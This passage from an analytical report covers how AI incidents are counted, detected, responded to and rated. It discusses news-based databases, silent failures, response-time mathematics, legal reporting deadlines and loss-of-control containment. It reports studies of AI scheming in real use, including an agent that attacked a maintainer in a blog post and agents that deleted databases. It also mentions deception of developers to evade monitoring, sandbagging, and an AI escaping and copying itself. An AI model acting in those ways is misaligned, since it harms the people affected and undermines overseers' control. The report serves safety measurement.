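The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, identifies incidents automatically, using only news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible harm) and unrelated events. The page gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, about 10 and about 30. The OECD adopted this method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older cases, so a trend that spans that date may partly reflect the change of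 classifier.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository accepts submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident begins with "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*), so it excludes failures that stay private.

A failure reaches a news-based list only if someone notices it, a journalist hears of it, and an editor finds it interesting. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues that this favours events that are novel or emotive, have a human story, or cause harm that is easy to measure, such as a death. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting, and to under-represent harm inside private organisations or in routine administration.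 Local news will probably cover a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, but may never cover software that slightly underpays thousands of benefit claimants, even if the total harm is larger.

### Near misses and failures that safeguards contained

The AI Incident Database accepts near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. In one of Atherton and McGregor's examples, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. The rule is sensible for a catalogue of harm, but it leaves out most cases where a safeguard worked.

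Without records of contained failures, nobody can use the database to estimate *dtc*, the share of failures that monitoring contains. Suppose one system has 1,000 failures, of which its safeguards contain 900, and another has 100 failures and no safeguards. Each has 100 uncontained failures, and if a fifth of those cause harm, each system produces 20 harms. Even if every harm were reported, the database would have 20 entries for each system.

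Mature high-risk industries routinely record near misses as part of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Legal definitions of an incident also conflict. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even before any harm, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk.

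Sidhu and colleagues list other gaps that make incident counts hard to compare. There is no agreed rule for when one incident ends and the next begins, or for whether the same failure in many deployments counts as one incident or many. Evidence of a single failure may be scattered among a developer, a cloud provider and the company whose product uses the model, and it is unclear who should combine that evidence. Providers have no common procedure for sorting alerts, and regulators have not settled how much an initial report should say about causes. Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines and a reporting template to address these gaps.

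Aviation has clearer rules for events that fall short of an accident. The Aviation Safety Network's database of air accidents and incidents includes near collisions and runway incursions in severity grades A and B, along with take-offs from a taxiway or the wrong runway. Aviation also has a good measure of exposure, passenger miles. According to the AI Incident Database, fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970 because of decades of improvements in safety systems and training. That figure accounts for the growth in flying but does not isolate the effect of near-miss reporting. A comparable figure for AI would require counting tasks or hours of use as well as harms.

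### What a rising count can mean

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

**recorded incidents = tasks × failures per task × share of failures recorded**

A database's monthly count of recorded failures could rise from 100 to 300 without AI systems failing more often per task. This would happen if people gave the systems twice as many tasks and the share of failures recorded rose from 10 to 15 per cent. The total number of failures would still double, from 1,000 to 2,000, so more people might come to harm.

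A developer with access to its own logs could tell whether a rise in recorded incidents comes from greater use, better detection or reporting, or more failures per task. It would first divide the number of incidents by the number of tasks to remove the effect of greater use, then run the same detector and the same human audit on random samples of logs from before and after the rise. Because the detection method stays fixed, a change in the rate found is good evidence of a change in failures per task, provided the detector works equally well on failures from both periods. The developer could check this by planting similar failures in both samples. Outsiders, who usually lack such logs, could look separately at harms that are hard to overlook, such as deaths or long outages. If only minor incidents are increasing, better reporting is a more likely explanation, though not the only one.

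The choice of denominator can reverse the apparent trend. The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' profits, even if systems failed as often as before. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that a theme's share may increase, decline or come and go. These shares are useful for tracking media attention, but they do not show how many failures occurred.

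### Incidents that users report themselves

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to avoid relying on news reports by collecting what users post about their own AI systems. They were looking for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers do not want. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 they gathered 3,391,950 posts from X that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

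| Measure | First month | Final month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts expressing a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

The two lower rows are baselines for how much people discussed the subject. Incidents grew almost three times as much as the posts that passed screening, so more discussion is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Neither baseline measures use. Several new models and tools for building AI agents came out during those five months, and if agents did three times as much work at the end as at the start, that alone could account for the remaining growth. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use, more capable models, changes in reporting or a greater tendency to misbehave could each have contributed. They say they lack the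 denominator needed to estimate that tendency.

The total of 698 incidents also needs careful interpretation. The researchers call them "scheming-related" because some involve misbehaviour without concealment and others involve concealment without misbehaviour. Of these, 516 scored 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In that one, an agent offered code to a widely used software library, then published a blog post attacking the maintainer who rejected it. Some of the other incidents caused damage, including deleted databases, but many of these could be ordinary mistakes.

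Two experts rated 52 selected posts to check the scoring. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. These scores are respectable for a difficult judgement, but 52 posts are far too few to measure a small false-alarm rate. If the model wrongly passed 0.2 per cent of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 it passed would be false alarms.

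Collecting users' posts finds failures that other methods miss. The AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of these incidents, and the posts confirm that some behaviours previously seen mainly in experiments also occur in ordinary use. But users post only when they notice something strange, so an AI system that successfully hides its behaviour will not appear in the data. The researchers found no cases of sandbagging, for instance, and attribute this to sandbagging being specific to tests.

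### Failures that raise no alert

A silent failure triggers no alert and is discovered only through an audit, a complaint or visible damage. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tries to measure how common such failures are. Bajaj calls a measurement blind to a failure if it gives a normal reading while the system is failing and no other signal in place reveals the problem. In some of the cases, no available signal could have revealed it, but more often a known kind of monitor would have worked and nobody had installed it.

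Bajaj, an independent researcher, assembled 50 incidents. Of these, 36 came from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings, company accounts of outages and press reports, and 14 were synthetic composites that she built from anonymised patterns of failure in businesses. She labelled each incident "immediate" if an alert fired within minutes, "delayed" if discovery took hours to days, and "silent" if people found it only by audit, complaint or manual review weeks to months later. By her count, 19 of the 36 public incidents (53 per cent) were silent.

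| Class of failure | Public incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance, such as leaked personal data | 13 | 8 | 72 hours |
| Integration of the model with other software | 10 | 4 | 48 hours |
| Evaluation, where the tests or monitoring are at fault | 5 | 5 | 720 hours |
| Infrastructure, such as outages | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Model drift, where behaviour changes unannounced | 4 | 2 | 120 hours |
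| Operational processes | 0 | none | none |

The five evaluation failures are silent by definition, since the class consists of cases in which the measuring system itself failed. They therefore provide no evidence about how often other failures escape notice. Without them, the count is 14 of 31, or 45 per cent. At least two of the five are general problems with benchmarks, such as test questions leaking into training data, and it is doubtful whether they count as production incidents.

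The samples are also small. Even if the remaining 31 cases were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the silent share would run from about 29 to 62 per cent. For model drift, with two silent cases out of four, it would run from about 15 to 85 per cent. The 14 composites add no independent evidence because Bajaj wrote them herself. She takes the result to be robust because adding them gives almost the same overall share, 52 per cent.

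Selection could bias the share of silent failures in either direction. Failures that an alert stopped within minutes rarely end up in court, which makes silent failures look more common, but failures that nobody ever discovered are also missing, which has the opposite effect. The detection times also exclude the longest possible delays, because every incident in the dataset eventually came to light. Bajaj acknowledges that public records favour severe cases. She reports that 83 per cent of incidents were critical or high in severity in her text but 81 per cent in her table of results, a difference of one incident in 36. The same table gives 85 per cent for the ten public integration failures, which is impossible with ten cases but matches 11 of the 13 cases including composites.

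Bajaj applied all the labels herself. A second annotator, Mukund Pandey, then classified 20 of the incidents and agreed with her every time. Bajaj discloses that Pandey also wrote one of the papers she cites. More importantly, he checked only the class of failure, so nobody else has checked which incidents were silent, and that label is debatable. Bajaj opens with *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, as an example of a failure that no measurement caught, but her dataset lists it as delayed. The dataset also lists a composite case as delayed, although a team discovered it after three weeks by reading old support tickets, which fits her definition of silent.

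Operators' records avoid some of the selection bias in public sources. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study by Yan and colleagues in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative AI cloud services. That figure is not directly comparable with Bajaj's because it comes from a different population. Both results suggest that automated alerts miss a substantial share of the failures that people later recognise, but neither gives a value for *d*.

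### Estimating how many failures nobody recorded

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the size of a population that nobody can count in full. Biologists use it for fish: they mark a first catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch is already marked. Two lists of incidents can serve as the two catches:

**estimated total = (length of list A × length of list B) / number on both**

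Suppose list A has 120 incidents, list B has 90, and 30 appear on both. List A contains a third of the incidents on list B. If list B is a fair sample of all failures, list A should contain about a third of all failures too, so the estimated total is 3 × 120, or 360. Together the lists contain 120 + 90 − 30 = 180 different incidents, so by this estimate people found half of the failures and missed the other 180. Chance alone leaves a 95 per cent range of roughly 270 to 440 for the total.

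The method assumes that appearing on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. Lists that draw on the same news stories break this assumption, because a widely covered event is likely to reach both. Suppose there were 720 failures in total. Two independent lists of 120 and 90 incidents would share about 15. If common sources raise the overlap to 30, the formula gives 360 failures, half the true total. The 180 distinct incidents on the two lists then imply a detection rate of 50 per cent, when the real rate is 25 per cent.

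A longer list would not solve the problem if both lists depend entirely on the news. A failure the press never covers cannot appear on either list, so the overlap between them cannot be used to estimate how many such failures there were. At best, it gives an estimate of how many failures the press covered.

Other errors make the estimate too high. If an editor doesn't notice that two entries describe the same event, the overlap looks smaller and the estimated total grows. This could easily happen with current databases. When *Why We Need to Know More* compared their fields in 2022, the AI Incident Database recorded beginning and ending dates, while AIAAIC recorded only the year. The OECD warns that its monitor is likely to treat articles published more than four days after an event as describing a separate event. Differences in definition also reduce the overlap, because a hazard that qualifies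 for only one list cannot appear on both. An analyst would have to restrict the lists to the same kind of failure over the same period before comparing them.

Developers are better able to use the method because they can compare lists with different origins, such as monitor alerts and customer complaints. The overlap between lists can still mislead, however. For example, OpenAI's coding monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported. With complete overlap, the formula estimates a total equal to the number of cases the monitor flagged, which implies that the monitor missed none. That conclusion holds only if employees were as likely to notice the failures the monitor missed as the ones it caught.

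## Response delay and whether it beats the harm

Detecting a failure prevents harm only if someone or something then acts in time. In the containment formula, the probability of this is *t*, the timely response probability. Companies and regulators tend to record delays instead, such as the hours a team took to end an outage or the days a company took to tell a regulator. Whether a delay is short enough depends on the harm-onset window, the time between a failure and the start of its harm. For example, a one-hour response is fast enough if the harm takes a week to develop, but too slow if it takes a minute.

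### The incident clock

Suppose a company's AI agent starts copying customer records to a public server, and seven hours later a criminal begins to use them. The incident might unfold like this:

| Event | What happens | Hours since onset |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The agent starts copying records | 0 |
| First signal | A monitor raises an alert about unusual traffic | 2 |
| Recognition | An engineer reads the alert and sees that something is wrong | 5 |
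| *Harm begins* | *A criminal uses the records* | *7* |
| Attribution | The team traces the traffic to the agent | 9 |
| Containment | The team cuts off the agent and closes the server | 10 |
| Notification | The company tells a regulator | 34 |
| Repair | A corrected agent goes back into service | 82 |

The company could truthfully report a response time of 3 hours (first signal to recognition), 8 hours (first signal to containment), 10 hours (onset to containment) or 77 hours (recognition to repair). Only the 10-hour figure can be compared with the seven-hour harm-onset window, because both are measured from onset. Reporting the 3-hour figure would make it seem that the team acted in time, although containment came three hours too late.

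The order of events can vary. A company may notify a regulator before it contains a failure, and it can often contain the failure before it knows the cause. If the engineer in the example had closed the server as soon as they read the alert, the company would have contained the failure two hours before the harm.

Srivastava's definition of *t* counts a response as timely if somebody acts before harm begins, but assumption A5 requires containment before harm begins. If harm begins between hours 6 and 10, an engineer who starts work at hour 6 and achieves containment at hour 10 meets the definition but violates the assumption. The calculations here therefore measure response delay from onset to containment.

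### From two delays to a probability

If *W* is the harm-onset window and *R* is the response delay, then *t* is the probability that *R* is shorter than *W*. The simplest model treats both as exponential, so the chance of the harm starting in the next minute stays the same however long people have already waited, and likewise for the response. It also treats them as independent, so a slow response is no more likely when the harm is fast.

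If the average window is *w*, the probability that harm has not begun by time *x* is e^(−*x*/*w*). If the average response takes *r*, the probability density of a response at time *x* is (1/*r*)e^(−*x*/*r*). Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible times gives:

*t* = ∫ (1/*r*) e^(−*x*/*r*) e^(−*x*/*w*) d*x* = (1/*r*) / (1/*r* + 1/*w*), with the integral running from 0 to infinity

This simplifies to:

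***t* = *w* / (*w* + *r*)**

If harm starts after 12 hours on average, a team with a mean response time of 6 hours has a *t* of 12/18, or 0.67, and a team with a mean of 24 hours has a *t* of 12/36, or 0.33. The first section's worked example had a loss of $10 a task without monitoring, a *d* of 0.9 and a *c* of 0.8. With those values, the faster team would reduce the loss to $5.20 a task and the slower team would reduce it to $7.60.

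Real incidents may well break the independence assumption, since a complicated attack can do damage quickly and take a long time to contain. Suppose half of all failures cause harm after 2 hours on average and take 10 hours to contain, while the other half cause harm after 22 hours and take 2 hours to contain. The averages are still 12 hours to harm and 6 hours to contain, so the formula gives 0.67. Applying it to each half separately gives 0.17 and 0.92, and the true *t* is their average, 0.54. If the team contained the urgent failures in 2 hours and the others in 10, *t* would rise to 0.59 with no change in the average response time.

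Counting failures that would never have caused harm also inflates *t*, because any response to them comes "before harm begins". In the worked example, only one failure in five is harmful. Suppose the team responds in time to a third of the harmful failures and, by definition, to all the rest. Its recorded *t* is then 0.87, which gives an expected loss of $3.76 a task, while the true loss is $7.60. A3 fails here, and the remedy is to calculate *t* only from failures that would have led to harm, so far as anyone can identify them.

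The harm-onset window is also difficult to observe. When a team contains a failure in time, nobody learns when the harm would have started. An analyst who averages only the windows that ended in harm will underestimate *w*, because containment is more likely to cut short the longer ones. Suppose 30 potentially harmful failures occur, harm comes first in 10 and containment in 20, and the time from onset to whichever came first totals 120 hours. Under the exponential model, the right estimate of *w* is the total time at risk divided by the number of harms, which is 120/10 = 12 hours, while the 10 observed windows would average only about 4 hours.

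### Why a mean response time misleads

The formula can use mean times alone because the mean determines the whole of an exponential distribution. With other distributions, two teams with the same mean response time can have very different chances of responding before the harm occurs. Suppose three teams each average 6 hours. The first always takes 6 hours, the second takes 1 hour in 95 per cent of cases and 101 hours in the other 5 per cent, and the third has exponentially distributed response times.

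| Team | *t* if harm starts at 5 hours | *t* if harm starts at 12 hours | *t* if the window is exponential with a 12-hour mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 hours | 0 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Usually 1 hour, sometimes 101 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Exponential, mean 6 hours | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

The second team does far better than the first when harm starts at 5 hours and slightly worse when it starts at 12. With an exponential window, the perfectly consistent team has the lowest *t* of any team with the same mean response time. Much of the risk comes early, so responding faster than the mean gains more than responding slower by the same amount loses.

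Mean response times are more informative when damage accumulates steadily. If an outage costs $10,000 an hour from the moment it begins, two teams that each average 6 hours will lose the same amount over many outages, however their times are spread. Here, as at Knight Capital, a faster response reduces severity instead of raising *t*. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of harm it faces before choosing what to report. The share of incidents contained within the relevant window is the most useful figure for harm with a distinct start, and the total duration of failures is the most useful for harm that builds up.

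### Delays measured in technical incidents

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines all 156 high-severity incidents in Microsoft's systems for running AI models between April and June 2025. Most were ordinary engineering problems. About 60 per cent were failures of the software that runs the models, often requests that timed out.

They measure three intervals: onset to detection, detection to diagnosis, and onset to mitigation, when the service is healthy again. They found that a quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate in April and about 49 hours in May. They attribute the increase to manual work, particularly emergency code changes, which engineers had to validate before release. These changes resolved 28 per cent of the incidents.

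In 75 of the 156 incidents, engineers took no action beyond monitoring, a category that covers problems that were temporary or fixed themselves. Time to mitigation in those cases measures how long the problem lasted, not how long people took to act. Monitors detected 115 incidents (74 per cent) before any customer reported them, though this share covers only known, severe incidents. Because an outage can affect customers as soon as it starts, these delays mostly concern severity rather than *t*.

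Automated responses can be much faster. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built an incident-response system into AI agents that write code, control a simulated household robot or use a web browser. After each step, AIR uses rules written in ordinary language to check the result for problems, such as a sensitive file ending up in an unprotected folder. If it finds one, the agent follows instructions to contain the problem and restore a safe state. AIR then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future, a stage that Xiao and colleagues call eradication.

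| Agent | Check | Response | Eradication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7 seconds | 11 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Simulated robot | 9 seconds | 22 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Browser | 12 seconds | 26 seconds | 36 seconds |

Checking and responding together took 17 to 38 seconds on average. But the check starts only after the agent has acted, and some damage is immediate. Xiao and colleagues treat the outcome as irreversible for 18 of the 25 kinds of incident tested with the code agent, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online. Those 18 kinds account for 445 of the 567 incidents the agent caused, and in these cases AIR could only try to prevent a repeat. A classifier like the one in Claude Code avoids this problem by blocking actions before they run.

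The checks also slow harmless work. Safe tasks took 40 seconds instead of 27 for the simulated robot and 91 instead of 65 for the browser agent. Xiao and colleagues suggest running a smaller, faster model alongside the agent, with a short pause between steps so that the smaller model can interrupt before the next one.

Both studies concern narrow technical incidents. Microsoft's engineers were restoring a service they operated themselves, and the researchers wrote the rules used in AIR's main tests from each benchmark's descriptions of its risks. Neither result shows how long a company would take to recognise an unfamiliar failure or one that an AI system was hiding. Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing AIR's times with figures for whole security breaches, which often run from days to months. Even Bajaj's median of 72 hours for detecting safety and compliance failures is thousands of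 times longer than AIR's full cycle.

### How rarely averages reveal an improvement

Companies often track mean time to recovery or mean time to mitigation to see whether a new tool or procedure has helped. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report by Davidovič, tested whether such averages can detect a real improvement. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) Davidovič used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random experiment many times and counts the outcomes.

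Davidovič started from the incident durations of three companies. In each run, he compared a group of unchanged incidents with a group in which every incident was 10 per cent shorter. The shortened group still had a longer mean duration in 38 per cent of runs for the first company, 40 per cent for the second and 20 per cent for the third, according to Blameless' *What are MTTx metrics good for*. The third company had 609 incidents in 2019, against 173 and 103 for the others, in figures that Nash (2022) reproduces.

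Most incidents are short and a few are extremely long, so whichever group happens to have the longest incidents tends to have the higher mean duration. The mean can also improve by chance when nothing has changed.

*Measuring Incident Duration*, an online analysis that builds on Davidovič's work, examines how many incidents would be enough to detect an improvement. It assumes that durations are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a median of 70 minutes and 5 per cent of incidents lasting more than nine hours. It compares geometric means, which are less sensitive to extreme values, and counts a success when the improved group is better by a statistically significant margin.

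| Incidents in each group | True reduction in duration | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 25% | 36% |
| 100 | 50% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 96% |

A company with about 100 incidents a year would need 80 years of records to detect a 10 per cent improvement reliably. The jump in Microsoft's figures may be due to chance. If its durations varied as much as those in this simulation, and each month had a third of the incidents, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 32 and 49 hours about a fifth of the time.

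Nash (2022), in *Tales from the VOID*, uses nearly 2,000 public incident reports from 660 organisations to argue that mean time to resolve is unreliable. Later reports from the same project urged companies to abandon such measures. *Measuring Incident Duration* agrees about the mean but argues that durations are still useful when analysts pool data from many organisations or look for large changes. That seems right for AI too, but pooling works only if every company starts and stops timing at the same events.

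Counting the share of incidents contained before harm would measure the right quantity, but it also needs large samples. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in *t* from 0.6 to 0.7, a company would need about 350 incidents before the change and 350 after it, which is too many to expect for severe incidents.

### What starts a legal reporting clock

Legal deadlines measure a different interval, from a company's awareness of an incident to its notification of an authority. The European Union's AI Act sets three deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, as consolidated in July 2026. A provider must report most serious incidents within 15 days after it or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious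 and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These are outer limits, and in ordinary cases the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first.

A separate reporting duty covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance on Article 73. The EU's Code of Practice for such models, published in July 2025, sets the deadlines for companies that sign it. Once a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

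California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, allowed 72 hours from when a developer learns of a safety incident or of facts giving it reason to believe one has occurred. The governor signed the act that December with agreed amendments, and her office said the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred.

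| Rule | What starts the clock | Longest time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Developer learns of the incident or has reason to believe in one | 72 hours |

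The difference between having reason to believe an incident occurred and having determined that it did could matter more than the number of hours in the deadline. In the example of the copied records, a developer might have reason to believe at hour 5 and make a formal determination only days later. A deadline that depends on a company's own judgement also gives the company a reason to delay that judgement.

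None of these clocks starts at onset. A company that discovers a failure after 30 days and reports it 15 days later has met a 15-day deadline, even though the failure began 45 days before the report. Compliance with a deadline therefore provides no evidence about *t*. A report can still help an authority warn other companies or order changes. Article 73 requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, so in an ordinary case up to 22 days can pass between the company becoming aware of the failure and official action. Shaffer Shane and colleagues observe that an effective emergency response may need information within hours or even minutes.

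Article 73 could also delay a response. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not investigate in ways that alter the AI system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule preserves evidence and covers investigation rather than containment, but engineers often investigate a fault and fix it in the same few steps. The quickest way to comply is to notify early with an incomplete report. Under the Commission's draft guidance, according to the law firm Freshfields' commentary *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the organisation using the system takes over the provider's obligations if the provider does not answer within 24 hours.

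### A target that starts at onset

Public health has a more mature measure, the 7-1-7 target, which Frieden and colleagues proposed in *The Lancet* in 2021. It allows seven days to detect a suspected outbreak after it emerges, then one day to notify the responsible health authority, and another seven days to complete a set of early response actions, including starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and beginning countermeasures.

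The first interval starts when the disease emerges, before anyone knows there is a problem. For a disease not normally present in a country, emergence is the day the first known patient developed symptoms, which investigators usually have to work out afterwards. Slow detection therefore lowers the score, but it would not affect whether a legal deadline that starts with awareness is met.

Bochner and colleagues (2023, *The Lancet Global Health*) applied the target retrospectively to 41 public health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Detection was fast enough in 22 events (54 per cent), notification in 29 (71 per cent) and early response in 20 (49 per cent). Eleven events (27 per cent) met all three parts. If success on each part were independent, about eight would have done so, which suggests that countries or events that did well on one part tended to do well on the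 others.

Because the target has separate parts, a health ministry can see whether it is losing time in local clinics, in passing on reports or in the response itself, most of which a single average would have hidden. The results cover only outbreaks that somebody eventually detected, and they measure timeliness rather than lives saved. A developer could adopt the same structure for AI incidents, but with different time limits. A seven-day limit makes sense for a disease that spreads over weeks but would be useless for an agent that can delete a database in seconds, so the developer would have to base each limit on an estimate of the harm-onset window for that kind of failure.

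### The speed and cost of containing a loss of control

In the most extreme incidents, containment may do great damage. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. His framework is conceptual, contains no measured response times, and does not cover detection or verification. It does explain why there is a trade-off between responding quickly and limiting the damage the response causes.

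Gruetzemacher divides the cases in which control can be regained into two groups. In accidental cases, AI systems interact in ways that nobody intended, perhaps too fast for people to follow. He recommends circuit breakers for these, which are preset automatic controls that interrupt the process and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. In adversarial cases, an AI system actively works against human control. He recommends escalating measures for these, which require approval from progressively more senior people and are not relaxed until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

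That approval takes time, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that some incidents could unfold faster than people can decide. He describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on a few identifiable computers, before it has spread copies of itself. This period is a harm-onset window, although he doesn't use that term. If approval took longer than the window, *t* would be close to zero.

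He sorts containment measures into three classes by cost:

- **Class 0** disrupts a single data centre at most.
- **Class 1** restricts important infrastructure, for example by shutting down networks or regions of cloud computing.
- **Class 2** shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity, and could affect billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical supplies.

Gruetzemacher proposes using each class only when the incident would do roughly as much damage as the containment. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive. He wants very high confidence before anyone takes such a step, but concedes that people may be unable to reach it quickly.

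The rule needs to account for uncertainty as well as the size of the harm. Suppose containment costs $1 billion and would prevent $4 billion of damage if the threat is real. Acting at once is better than doing nothing if the chance of a real threat is above 25 per cent. Now suppose officials could instead spend six hours on a check that settles the question, but a real threat starts causing harm after 12 hours on average, and containment is worthless once harm begins. Under the exponential model, a real threat has a 39 per cent chance of causing harm before the check is finished.

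| Chance that the threat is real | Average net benefit of acting at once | Average net benefit of checking first |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.20 billion | $0.55 billion |
| 50% | $1.00 billion | $0.91 billion |

Checking is better at 30 per cent because it avoids many needless shutdowns, but acting at once is slightly better at 50 per cent. The monitor's false-alarm rate therefore affects how fast an official should respond, and a developer can't choose a response target without knowing it.

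Preparation can reduce the conflict. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments hold regular drills and decide in advance what would activate an emergency plan. Drills would also provide some measured response times for incidents that have not happened, although people who expect a drill will probably respond faster than they would to a real emergency. Gruetzemacher would invest in backup supplies of food, medicine and power, partly because officials are more likely to approve a shutdown if they know people can survive it.

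The response delay may also start again after containment. Gruetzemacher warns that if officials restore networks before they have removed every copy of a hostile system, they return to roughly the conditions that existed before containment. In an ordinary outage, restarting too early might add a few hours of downtime. After a Class 1 or Class 2 shutdown, officials would have to weigh the danger of restarting too early against the damage done by each additional day without networks or power.

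## Severity thresholds, ratings and rare extreme losses

Detection and response determine how many failures cause harm. The last term of the containment formula, E[S | H, F], is the average severity of the harms that still occur. It is probably the hardest term to estimate, because records contain many small harms and very few large ones. People also use the word "severity" for three different quantities.

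### Realised severity, potential severity and capability

- **Realised severity** is the damage that a harm actually did.
- **Potential severity** is the damage that an event could have done under stated conditions, for example if a safeguard had failed.
- **Capability to cause harm** is what a system could do if somebody gave it the right tools, access and instructions.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records, and a technician restores them from a backup ten minutes later. The realised severity is ten minutes of disruption. The potential severity might be weeks of missed treatment if there had been no backup, or a day of confusion if the backup had been a day old. The agent is capable of wider harm, since it could also delete other hospitals' records if it had access to them. In a report, "high-severity incident" could refer to the realised severity, the potential severity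 or the agent's capability.

The containment formula requires realised severity, because entering the weeks of missed treatment would count damage that the backup prevented. Potential severity is used to decide how carefully to test a system. Srivastava judges it before giving any credit for safeguards, and does not lower the classification when a developer adds one. Otherwise a developer could skip testing a backup on the grounds that deletions do little damage, even though the backup is what limits the damage.

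Capability findings are the easiest to mistake for severity because their labels sound alike. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI meant that the model, given suitable tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. This is a serious finding, but "Critical" is a grade of capability. To estimate harm, an analyst would also have to know who would use the model for attacks, how many attacks would succeed and how much damage each successful attack would do.

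It is also a mistake to treat everything at stake as the expected damage. A bank that uses AI to approve $2 billion of loans does not expect to lose $2 billion. Srivastava distinguishes between the total value of the activity, the part that AI influenced, the decisions that a failure affected, and the decisions that ended in harm. He then compares the loss with what would have been lost without AI. If the bank loses $3 million a year on bad loans approved by AI, and its human staff would have lost $4 million, the additional loss is minus $1 million a year.

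### Reach, duration and reversibility

A single figure for severity can hide how many people a harm affects, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it. Srivastava's proposed register of consequences records each separately.

Multiplying reach by duration is legitimate when both are real quantities, but the total is a poor guide to which of two outages is worse. An outage that affects 100,000 people for an hour and one that affects 11 people for a year both come to roughly 100,000 person-hours. An hour without access to a bank account is usually a nuisance, while a year without it could lead to someone losing their home.

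Srivastava sorts an agent's actions into four classes by reversibility: actions with no outside effect, actions a system can reverse automatically, actions people can reverse only with effort or compensation, and actions nobody can reverse. Deleting a file may fall into any of the last three, depending on the backups.

The class can also change with time. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, it can recover a deleted file on day 29 but not on day 31. Slow detection can therefore make a reversible harm permanent, as well as letting damage accumulate. In Bajaj's small set of incidents, failures of tests and monitoring took a median of 720 hours, or 30 days, to discover.

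### Why ratings cannot be multiplied or averaged

Many organisations rate severity from 1 to 5. These ratings are ordinal, meaning that they rank harms without measuring how much worse one is than another. A harm rated 4 is worse than one rated 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

Nevertheless, a common way to rank risks is to multiply a severity rating by a likelihood rating. The table applies this method to two invented risks.

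| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
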